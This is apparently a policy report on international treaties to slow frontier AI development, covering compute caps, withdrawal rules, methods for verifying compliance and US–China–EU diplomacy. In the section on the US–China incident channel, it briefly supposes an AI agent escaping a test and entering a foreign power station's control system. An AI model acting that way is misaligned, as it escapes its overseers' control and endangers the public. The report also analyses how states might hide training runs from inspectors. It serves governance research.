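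How often the cap is revised also matters. The treaty proposed by Miotti and Wasil would have members review the cap at least once a year. Scholefield and colleagues cite experts who want reviews as often as every couple of months. If training efficiency triples each year, a cap left unchanged for a year could admit models that once needed three times as much compute, compared with only about 1.2 times as much after two months.

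Under the halt, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. This gives an advantage to whichever country wants looser limits. That country can veto every reduction, and a fixed cap will allow more capable models as algorithms improve, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone to raise the cap. Negotiators could reverse this advantage by making the cap fall automatically each year unless both countries agree to keep it. The conditional treaty is more flexible because its institutes can revise the threshold themselves, but they would still have to agree on any revision.

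### Sharing benefits and leaving

Most countries don't train frontier models, so they give up little by promising not to race. But joining could expose them to inspections and to limits on future industries, and they would enjoy much of the added safety without joining. Benefits reserved for members help overcome this free-riding. In Barrett's example of five countries, a third country's payoff is 6 if it stays outside the treaty and 5 if it joins. A members-only benefit worth more than 1 would persuade it to join, and the same is true of the fourth and fifth countries.

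Trager and colleagues would have an international body share safe AI technology. Their certifying organisation could also monitor companies on behalf of countries that can't afford their own experts. The halt agreement has no article on sharing benefits, although its members could buy chips and run existing models under supervision, while outsiders could not. Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit sharing the most promising incentives, but their own treaty includes neither.

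Other proposals offer a joint laboratory, which would develop models too dangerous for anyone else to build and could give members a share in the results. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for such a laboratory. Sharing internet access to a finished model is safer than sharing chips or weights, which are much harder to take back. Access gives a country many of the benefits, and the operator can switch it off later. Technology supplied for peaceful use can also be diverted, as when India produced the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor supplied by Canada.

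The last provision, on withdrawal, addresses the risk that a state joins, lets its rivals slow down, and then leaves to race ahead. Under the halt, a country must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, destroy its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or remove them from its territory. It can face military action even after it has left.

A country that leaves in order to race is unlikely to hand over its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licence. These could make leaving pointless, but each country would give its main rival power over computers its economy depends on.

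Certification discourages withdrawal because a departing country loses access to the members' markets and perhaps to their chips, though it keeps the chips it already has. The conditional treaty includes no rule on withdrawal, so its negotiators would have to write one.

### What one design permits and another forbids

The differences are easiest to see in particular cases. The table asks whether each activity would be legal in a member country.

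| Activity | Halt | Conditional treaty | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company trains a general-purpose model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and has good evidence that it is safe | No | Yes, if the institutes accept the evidence | Yes, if it meets national rules based on the common standard |
| An army trains a model of the same size | No | Yes, on the same terms as a company | Yes, because the scheme excludes military AI |
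| A university publishes a much more efficient way to train general-purpose models | No, or only under monitoring | Yes | Yes, unless the standard forbids it |
| A company keeps 24 H100s in an undeclared building | No | Yes, though the seller may have to report the sale | Yes, unless the standard forbids it |
| A shop imports software that relies on AI from a country outside the agreement | Yes, unless sanctions apply | Yes | No, if the member has adopted the import ban |

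The halt is the strictest design in most of these cases, but it has no general ban on imports. A country could buy ordinary AI software from an outsider that trained nothing above the cap, whereas certification would punish that outsider for its weak laws. The halt's technical body could also permit projects such as medical software or self-driving cars, even above the cap, if it considered them safe.

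### Concentrated power and lost benefits

An agreement strong enough to stop AI development would give a few governments great power. Under the halt, the American and Chinese members of the council could amend the agreement for everyone, while the other members could only suggest changes. These two governments would also decide when frontier development resumed, and either could extend the halt indefinitely. Governments would also track researchers in sensitive fields, a power that an authoritarian state could easily abuse.

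Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is far more dangerous in this respect, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. They add that narrow powers and public reporting could limit abuse. Yet in a research agenda from earlier in 2025, two of them, Barnett and Scher, rated the risk of lasting authoritarian rule as medium under both a halt and light regulation like today's. Their case for a halt is stronger on loss of control, a risk they rated low under a halt and high under light regulation.

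The second objection is that the world could lose decades of benefits under a halt. Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among the disadvantages of a halt. People could still use today's models, and developers could build systems for particular tasks, but nobody would have more capable general models to help with medicine or science. Scher and colleagues answer that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify the sacrifice.

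That answer depends on the estimate of the risk. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand and expects large medical gains could reasonably reject a halt. The conditional treaty might suit that person better, because it stops only the models the institutes consider too dangerous. Its supporters must be confident that the warning will come in time. Scher and colleagues doubt that it will. They also point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how developers train the next one.

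### Whether a treaty could replace compliance law

A treaty binds states, but companies train most frontier models, so an AI agreement would have to require each member to bind its companies through domestic law. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit people and companies on its territory from doing what the convention forbids the state to do, and to make violations a crime. The United States ratified the convention in 1997 and passed a law to implement it in 1998. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to implement the Montreal Protocol.

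All three designs for an AI agreement depend on domestic law. The halt requires each member to ban large training runs on its territory and to set up an agency that can punish prohibited research. The conditional treaty needs governments that can order a company to pause. Certification consists largely of domestic law, since the organisation would judge each country's regulations and the trade bans would be national laws. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI's summary of the certification proposal, argues that national and regional rules alone will not be enough. That is a reason to keep those rules and add an international agreement.

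Several parts of the EU AI Act could serve a treaty, including its reporting duty and its compute threshold, which the Commission can change. The AI Office could use its existing powers to act as the EU's safety institute under a conditional treaty. EU law also protects whistleblowers who report breaches of the Act, and Scher and colleagues want similar protection in every member country. Scholefield and colleagues compare the trade restrictions in the certification scheme to the Act's ban on selling non-compliant systems in the EU, although the scheme's restrictions depend on the country a product comes from rather than on the product itself.

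The Act lacks the provisions that would limit the race most directly. It sets no maximum for training compute and doesn't require companies to get permission before they start training. It also doesn't require owners of large chip clusters to declare them, or cloud providers to report customers who train large models.

The exclusion of military AI would be harder to fix. National security remains the responsibility of the EU's member states, so they would probably have to join a treaty alongside the EU. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* finds similar exclusions in other countries' AI laws. It adds that governments often don't publish their rules for military AI, so outsiders can't know whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist.

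An international body verifying a treaty may also need different evidence than a domestic regulator does. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the two need substantially different things from controls built into chips. The AI Office can order a company in Europe to hand over records and fine it for lying, but China would want evidence it could trust even if it suspected the AI Office of helping the company.

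The best argument for pursuing a treaty instead of compliance rules is therefore political. Compliance law may reassure the public that someone is dealing with the danger, as Jacobs and Mannan feared, and use up time and attention that governments could have spent on a treaty. The EU negotiated the AI Act for three years and was amending it two years after it entered into force. An existing law can also let a government join a treaty without requiring anything new of companies, as the EU did with the Council of Europe's convention.

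It is much less clear that governments would have negotiated a stronger treaty without such laws. Domestic rules can also help prepare for an agreement by creating an agency with the necessary skills and giving companies a reason to want the same limits on their foreign rivals. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. The AI Act could help in a similar way if the AI Office learns to examine frontier models well. Without such an office, the EU would have trouble detecting a dangerous training run that it had promised to stop.

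## How compliance with an agreement could be verified

A state that has agreed to limit AI training needs to know, in time to respond, whether any other party is training or running models beyond the limit. Under the halt proposed by Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips could reach the cap in seven hours, so a yearly report would come much too late.

Checking declared sites is a different task from finding undeclared ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear inspections mainly check what states declare, which is how Iraq's secret programme escaped them.

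*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task of verification in a similar way. At declared data centres, a verifier has to confirm that models came from the training their developers reported and that the results of any safety tests are genuine. It also has to confirm that these data centres did no unreported work and that there are no hidden ones.

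### Seven methods and their readiness

| Method | What it observes | What it can miss | Secrets it could expose | Ready in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sales records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Chips sold before tracking began, and what any chip is computing | Customers and the size of their orders | Yes, if the few manufacturers cooperate |
| Satellite images and electricity data | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power use | Small sites, and what a large site is computing | Where a state has its large sites | Yes, for large sites |
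| On-site inspection | The number of chips and their connections | Sites unknown to the inspectors | Equipment and layout, and possibly models | Yes |
| Checks on what chips are computing | Power use, network traffic or saved traces of training | Chips outside the scheme | Models, data and training methods, unless the analysis is confidential | Mostly no |
| Reporting built into hardware | A chip's location or activity | Chips without the feature | A rough location, or details of the work | Mostly no |
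| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff know | Projects with few and loyal staff | Anything the staff know | Yes, but nobody knows how well it would work |
| Intelligence | Communications, payments and people's movements | Hard to judge from public information | Potentially anything | Yes |

Most technical methods of verification still need development. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that the vast majority would take years of research, but argued that physical access can often replace them. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranked 20 hardware mechanisms by feasibility and found that those most needed for a treaty were still in research and development. An agreement signed now would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into data centres, one of the methods governments and companies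 are most likely to resist.

### Checking a declared data centre

Inspectors could begin by counting the chips in a data centre and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but it doesn't show whether the chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out afterwards:

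1. At random moments, software built into each chip saves a copy of the model weights in the chip's memory. It also records a hash, a short code that identifies the copy without revealing its contents.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and ask the developer for the training record behind each hash.
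4. The inspectors and the developer repeat parts of the training to check that the record really leads to those weights. A genuine record shows how much computing the run used.

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in a forbidden run, so large runs are easier to catch. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must examine to have a 90 percent chance of catching a run within 30 days of its end. If the owner has 100,000 chips, catching a run of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP would require 24,300 inspections a year, while catching a run 400 times larger would require 60.

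Shavit assumes ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Under the same assumptions, verifying compliance with the halt's cap of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors.

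These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit. Shavit thinks a smaller excess matters less, because extra computing brings diminishing returns. The delay in detection is a more serious weakness, since a fast run could finish weeks before anyone found it. To find runs sooner, inspectors could look for those that have reached a fraction of the limit, but they would need to examine more chips.

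The scheme also depends on solving several technical problems. AI chips can do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell that work from training. No one had shown that inspectors could detect every forged training record. Repeating the training without exposing a company's secrets would require computers that both sides trust, and Baker and colleagues list building them among the remaining tasks.

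A verifier could also use sensors outside the chips, which don't require trust in the chips' software. In large training runs, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for recognising this rhythm from a meter on the whole facility. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Over a full day it also detected most of the disguised runs tested, and the most effective disguise made training much more expensive.

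Even low rates of false alarms add up. There are 288 five-minute periods in a day, so a rate of 1 percent per period would produce about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues get the rate down to 0.1 percent for a full day of readings, but with 1,000 sites that would still mean one false alarm a day. An alarm could therefore justify looking more closely at a site, but it would not be enough to support an accusation.

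The test used simulated power data, so the method may do worse in a real data centre. Other workloads with a similar pattern of power use can also cause false alarms. Because the meter can't distinguish permitted training from forbidden training, it would be most useful at sites that are allowed to run models but not train them.

Chips could also provide evidence of where they are and what they are computing. Servers in known places can check a chip's location by sending it a signal and timing the reply, since a reply from a distant chip cannot arrive as quickly as one from a nearby chip. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key that identifies the chip. A more ambitious design, known as FlexHEG, puts a secure processor next to each AI chip to compare the chip's work with what its owner declared. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test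 one version in less than two years, and then add it to existing chips. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still listed FlexHEG among its research priorities.

Such devices would give no information about data centres that don't have them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) acknowledges that governments might therefore continue the race in secret.

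### Finding an undeclared data centre

The supply of new AI chips is unusually easy to monitor. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), one company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Under an agreement, inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and governments could stop production if tracking failed.

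Existing chips are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving perhaps a million untraced. Those chips probably have many owners, but 1 percent of them gathered in one place could perform 10^24 FLOP in about three days if they were as fast as H100s.

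Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, but satellites can help find large sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found all those above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that level. This was one small study, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

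Investigators can use electricity records to find sites with a large and constant demand for power, but utilities would have to share the records, and cryptocurrency mines and some factories have similar demand. Looking for smaller sites also means checking many more places, since the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

A site with 1,000 H100s is too small for satellites to detect reliably. It could reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days, but would need more than nine months for 10^25 and almost eight years for 10^26. Satellite searches would therefore be much more useful for enforcing a high compute limit than for enforcing the halt. If a state deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s would escape detection.

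People may be the best source of information about a secret project, since a large one needs builders, engineers and managers, any of whom might report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests paying informants as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The Commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An agreement could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But Baker and colleagues point out that success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Interviews have the same weakness, and scientists have not established that polygraphs reliably detect lies.

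Intelligence agencies can search without the other state's permission. Nuclear arms treaties from SALT I to New START allowed this and barred the parties from interfering with each other's monitoring. But the evidence may be hard to use, because showing it to others could reveal how the government obtained it. Inspectors could settle whether a suspicion was correct by visiting the site, but under the halt the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory.

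### Three methods and a shared blind spot

Every verification method can fail, so most proposals combine several. Suppose an agreement uses three methods, each with a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent, so together they detect 87.5 percent of violations.

Now suppose that 40 percent of violations would take place at undeclared sites, and that all three methods work only at declared ones. Each method can still catch 50 percent of all violations, if it catches five out of six at declared sites. Together, the three would catch nearly every violation at declared sites and none at the others:

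0.6 × (1 − (1/6)^3) ≈ 60 percent.

A fourth method that works only at declared sites would leave the total detection rate at 60 percent. But a whistleblower programme that independently caught half of all violations, wherever they happened, would raise it to 80 percent. An agreement that already has power meters and inspectors at declared sites may therefore gain more from a whistleblower programme than from another sensor, even if the sensor is more accurate.

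Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence, and sensors such as power meters. They believe each could eventually verify compliance by itself. But their independence is hard to guarantee. Whistleblowers and interviews fail if everyone involved is loyal, and any method that starts from a list of known chips fails if the list is incomplete.

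The timing of detection also matters. If the three independent methods catch 87.5 percent of violations over a year, with the same chance of success each month, they catch only about 16 percent in the first month, so a short training run could finish before they detect it. However, a secret project would usually have to acquire chips and prepare a site before training, so inspectors might have much longer than the run itself to find it.

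Additional methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the three wrongly flags an innocent state in 5 percent of years, at least one will do so in about 14 percent of years. The parties would need a routine way to resolve suspicions, such as a short-notice visit, before imposing any penalty.

### The limits of monitoring chips

Chips bought before an agreement are a problem mainly at the start. If inspectors track all new chips, any hidden stock cannot grow, and it becomes less important as its chips age and newer ones outperform them. Owners would have to declare the chips they already have, and inspectors could attach external sensors to those that lack modern security features. But a state could still enter the agreement with a hidden reserve.

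Developers may also be able to spread one training run over many small sites. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. They warn that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites. At declared sites, one remedy is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still send text to users but could not efficiently take part in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

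Better algorithms are harder to deal with because they steadily reduce the number of chips a violator needs. If the compute needed keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a model that now takes 10,000 H100s will take only 1,000 in a little over two years, and a site that small is much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones remain possible at lower limits, but both become more expensive.

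An agreement could slow this decline by restricting research, but research leaves less physical evidence than training. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic advances behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had made about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could reliably find every group of chips that small.

Verification would therefore focus on researchers and their organisations. Scher lists 28 possible mechanisms, including interviews, search warrants, AI systems that check a company's code for forbidden work, and permanent auditors like the inspectors at every American nuclear power plant. He estimates that tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, few enough for governments to monitor. Researchers would eventually need more chips to test their ideas, because many that work in small experiments fail in large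 models. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. He expects AI systems to do much of the research by the time any agreement begins, and they are easier to copy and harder to find than human experts.

Running a model is harder to control than training it because, as Shavit notes, people with copies of some large models can run them on ordinary consumer hardware. Checking every use would mean monitoring private computers, which he considers unacceptable. Governments could instead require strong security to keep the weights of the most dangerous models inside monitored data centres, but that would not help with models whose weights are already public.

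Verification can show whether a party has followed a rule, but not whether the rule prevents harm. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, for which inspectors can compare physical measurements with objective standards. AI has no comparable test that reveals harmful outcomes in advance. This is a strong objection to a treaty that permits only safe models, but a weaker one to a cap on compute, because inspectors can measure chips and electricity. The halt would require inspectors to find smaller sites than the conditional treaty might, but they would not have to agree on whether a model is dangerous.

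Military AI is politically the hardest to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) concludes that detailed checks on AI in mobile devices such as weapons face severe political obstacles. Large military training runs use the same kinds of chips and data centres as civilian ones, but governments would be especially reluctant to let inspectors see them.

### How much confidence would be enough

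When the US Senate considered the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1988, the American negotiator Paul Nitze proposed a practical test for verification. He said it was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. Arms control treaties have never guaranteed that every violation will be detected, but by this test a treaty can still be worthwhile if small or slow violations go unnoticed.

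The confidence an AI agreement needs depends on what a violator could gain. Let p be the chance of catching a violation in time, G the gain if nobody catches it, and L the loss if somebody does. A state that cares only about its average result has no reason to cheat if

p × L > (1 − p) × G.

With three independent methods, the probability of detection, p, is 87.5 percent, and cheating is worthwhile only if the gain is more than seven times the loss. With the shared blind spot, p falls to 60 percent and the threshold falls to one and a half times the loss. Even the three independent methods have only a 16 percent chance of catching a violation within a month, so if detection has to come that quickly, a gain of one fifth of the loss is enough to make cheating worthwhile.

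A state that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance might consider the gain from cheating almost unlimited. By this calculation, no realistic level of detection would deter it unless other states could stop the project before it succeeded. But a state that fears losing control of superintelligence would expect to gain much less, and might not want to cheat at all.

In a stag hunt, states can cooperate with less confidence that others are complying, so imperfect checks can reassure them just as imperfect audits can reassure labs. Even with the shared blind spot, a clean result from methods that never raise false alarms would raise the probability that a rival is complying from 50 percent to about 71 percent. Shavit and others would also treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt.

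These calculations need estimates that nobody yet has. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* details how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040, but the group's *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about its estimates for secret projects. Before agreeing on any limit, governments could reduce some of this uncertainty by testing power meters in real data centres and paying independent teams to try to defeat the checks. Harack argues that such early work would make a later agreement cheaper and less of a security risk. A trial between friendly states would expose some of the methods' faults while little was at stake, though it would not prove that the methods work against a determined rival.

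## Which states would have to join, and what they have accepted so far

Any group of friendly states can try out verification methods, but an agreement to slow the race has to include the states that could defeat the agreement by staying out. A state could do that by hosting a frontier developer, selling chips or chip-making equipment to one, or taking in a project moved there to escape stricter rules elsewhere.

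### Whose participation is indispensable

The United States and China host nearly all the leading developers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. The data covered only part of the world's total and ended in March 2025, so the present shares may differ. If they are still roughly right, a treaty joined by every state except these two would cover about a tenth of this computing power.

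A ban on large training runs would stop the leaders of the AI race if only the United States and China adopted it, but it would have little effect without them, even if a hundred other states joined. Scher and colleagues estimate that a joint pause by the two countries would probably gain a couple of years even without enforcement elsewhere. Developers in other countries would eventually catch up, so wider membership mainly affects how long an agreement between the two could last.

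The most useful states to add would be those that supply the hardware. The chipmaker TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean, and ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch. If these states stayed out, a state that wanted to race could keep buying from their companies. These governments may not automatically follow Washington. The Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad, in *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي* (2026), reports that the Dutch foreign minister said export controls were his own country's decision and opposed an American bill to tighten restrictions on equipment sales to China.

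Taiwan raises a legal problem because China claims it as a province and would object to its joining a treaty as a state. Taiwan could take part in other ways. It belongs to the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory", and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects its nuclear plants although Taiwan is not a member.

Countries with large data centres matter even if they have no leading developer. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. A developer facing a treaty limit at home could likewise rent computing abroad, so the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which are building very large data centres, would also matter.

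Most other states could join later. They could admit inspectors and protect whistleblowers, and their consent would make the agreement look less like two powers deciding for everyone. But requiring all of them to ratify before the agreement takes effect would let any one of them block it.

### What the existing initiatives require

None of the main diplomatic initiatives limits training compute, capability or the pace of development. The table begins with the most specific commitments and ends with proposals.

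| Initiative | Who is in | Who is out | What it asks of participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call for AI safety and security, November 2026 | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway and ten companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI | The United States, China, Google and Meta | Voluntary commitments on testing, warnings and shutdowns |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | The United States and China | All other states | Talks, and a way to contact each other about incidents |
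| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | China and the other signatories | Apparently the United States | Cooperation on AI development and rules |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, created in 2025 | Open to all UN members | No UN member | Discussion |
| Joint statement at the UN General Assembly, September 2026 | 20 countries | The United States, among others | Exploring a new institution |
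| Technology stability board | Canada proposes it | It does not yet exist | Nothing yet |

The Paris Call contains the most definite promises about companies' conduct. BetaKit reports that the companies will allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also agree to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to follow common technical standards. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments. A company could keep all of them and still develop its next model as fast as it can.

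The World AI Cooperation Organization has a more formal structure but a different purpose. China proposed it in July 2025 to coordinate AI development and rules and to help developing countries share in the technology. States signed up to it in Shanghai a year later. Joining an international organisation can create legal duties, such as paying contributions, but these need not restrict anyone's AI. The United States is unlikely to let a body based in Shanghai set limits for American companies.

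The UN Global Dialogue can reach more states, but it has no power to make rules and covers only non-military AI. The UN General Assembly created it together with a panel of 40 scientists, who assess the evidence without prescribing policy. Their assessments could help states agree on what the risks are, which would matter in a stag hunt.

Of these texts, the General Assembly statement comes closest to the treaty proposals. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports 20 signatories, including Canada, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. The signatories want UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Crossing a threshold would therefore lead to a meeting, rather than the pause that can follow under the conditional treaty.

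Canada's technology stability board would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations that are not legally binding. The Financial Stability Board includes both the United States and China. An AI board without them would mostly make recommendations about developers in countries that had not joined. Global News (2026) reports that on 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that something had to be set up "very quickly" but did not confirm that the board would go ahead. Uuk reports that the open letter calling on EU leaders to fully enforce the AI Act also asked them to back the board.

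### The US–China dialogue

The US-China dialogue has the right participants but has produced little so far. The first AI talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington but made no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes. The White House did announce a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

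An incident channel between the United States and China could be useful even if both countries keep racing. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and entered the control system of a Chinese power station, Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, and a prompt explanation from Washington could prevent retaliation. But Washington could explain the incident only if it knew about it. Paul Triolo, an analyst quoted by VOA, says both governments would first need domestic rules that make major AI companies report serious incidents. The AI Act already contains such a duty for the EU, so compliance law can supply information that an international agreement needs.

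Some people on the Chinese side apparently want firmer rules for the channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, called for a shared definition of major risk, deadlines for reporting, and measures against a side that fails to report. These rules would make the channel more than a means of communication, but a state could report every accident on time and still build its models as fast as it likes.

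Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Bessent later said the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Even if well monitored, such a rule would cover only how armies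 use AI, and developers could still build more capable models.

Both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (United Daily News, 2026). By early December neither government seems to have published a result, and it is unclear whether the round took place. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That would be a modest but useful step, because an agreement that depends on test results requires each country to understand the other's tests.

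Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, also quoted by VOA, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What Washington, Beijing and Brussels want

Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he said such rules would destroy the technology's "tremendous potential". He also wants to preserve America's lead, which Bessent considers necessary to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI. The argument about the lead deserves an answer from treaty advocates, because the country that is ahead gives up the most by stopping. If China cheated undetected, the United States would have lost its advantage and gained no safety. Better verification would weaken this objection, but it would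 do less to persuade Trump, who calls the technology "almost completely good" and so would see less danger for a treaty to prevent.

Trump opposes international control but has still dealt with China directly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk. But Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

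China speaks more favourably of international rules. Its foreign ministry wants the UN to have a central role in AI governance and describes the dialogue with Washington as an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. This position commits China to little as long as the United States refuses to negotiate limits. China does not appear to have offered to cap its own training or let foreign inspectors into its data centres. It may suspect that a limit would make America's lead permanent, particularly if the United States kept restricting China's access to chips.

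The EU is trying again for a global pact after the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a pact more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen sees an opportunity to work with Congress, though she expects it to take time. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, is pursuing a pact through the G7, the G20 and the UN. China belongs to the G20 and the UN but not to the G7.

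The elections may do more for American regulation than for a treaty. Congress can pass laws that bind American developers, though Trump can veto them. It cannot negotiate a treaty in his place, and he has two years left in office. Some Democrats want far-reaching restrictions. Representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If the United States did this alone, it would accept the disadvantages of restraint without any promise from China. Critics see the same weakness in the AI Act.

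### If a treaty is out of reach

Alternatives to a treaty have to influence states that have not agreed to it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, they would have to lower an outsider's payoff from racing, or raise its payoff from restraint, by more than 1 point. In a stag hunt, evidence that others are holding back may be enough.

Coordination among companies does the least to restrain those outside the agreement. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down together, Google, Meta and the Chinese developers could overtake them. The two companies could not penalize these rivals, and competition law restricts what companies may agree on. The White House Accord includes more of the American developers, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Its signatories have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with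 signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Coordination among companies looks more promising if the reluctant ones share some of the others' fears. Meta's chief executive wants to press ahead, but its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a vastly more capable superintelligence. A company whose leaders share that doubt might slow down if it could see its rivals doing so, but no company can assure it that China will slow down too.

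A club of willing states could put more pressure on outsiders only if it gave members something it denied to everyone else. The Paris Call doesn't do this. Google can stay out and still sell its models in all six countries. If a club made its safety rules a condition of sale, Google would have to weigh access to those markets against the value of moving faster. The EU's market is large enough to affect that decision, but a Chinese developer with few European customers could ignore it.

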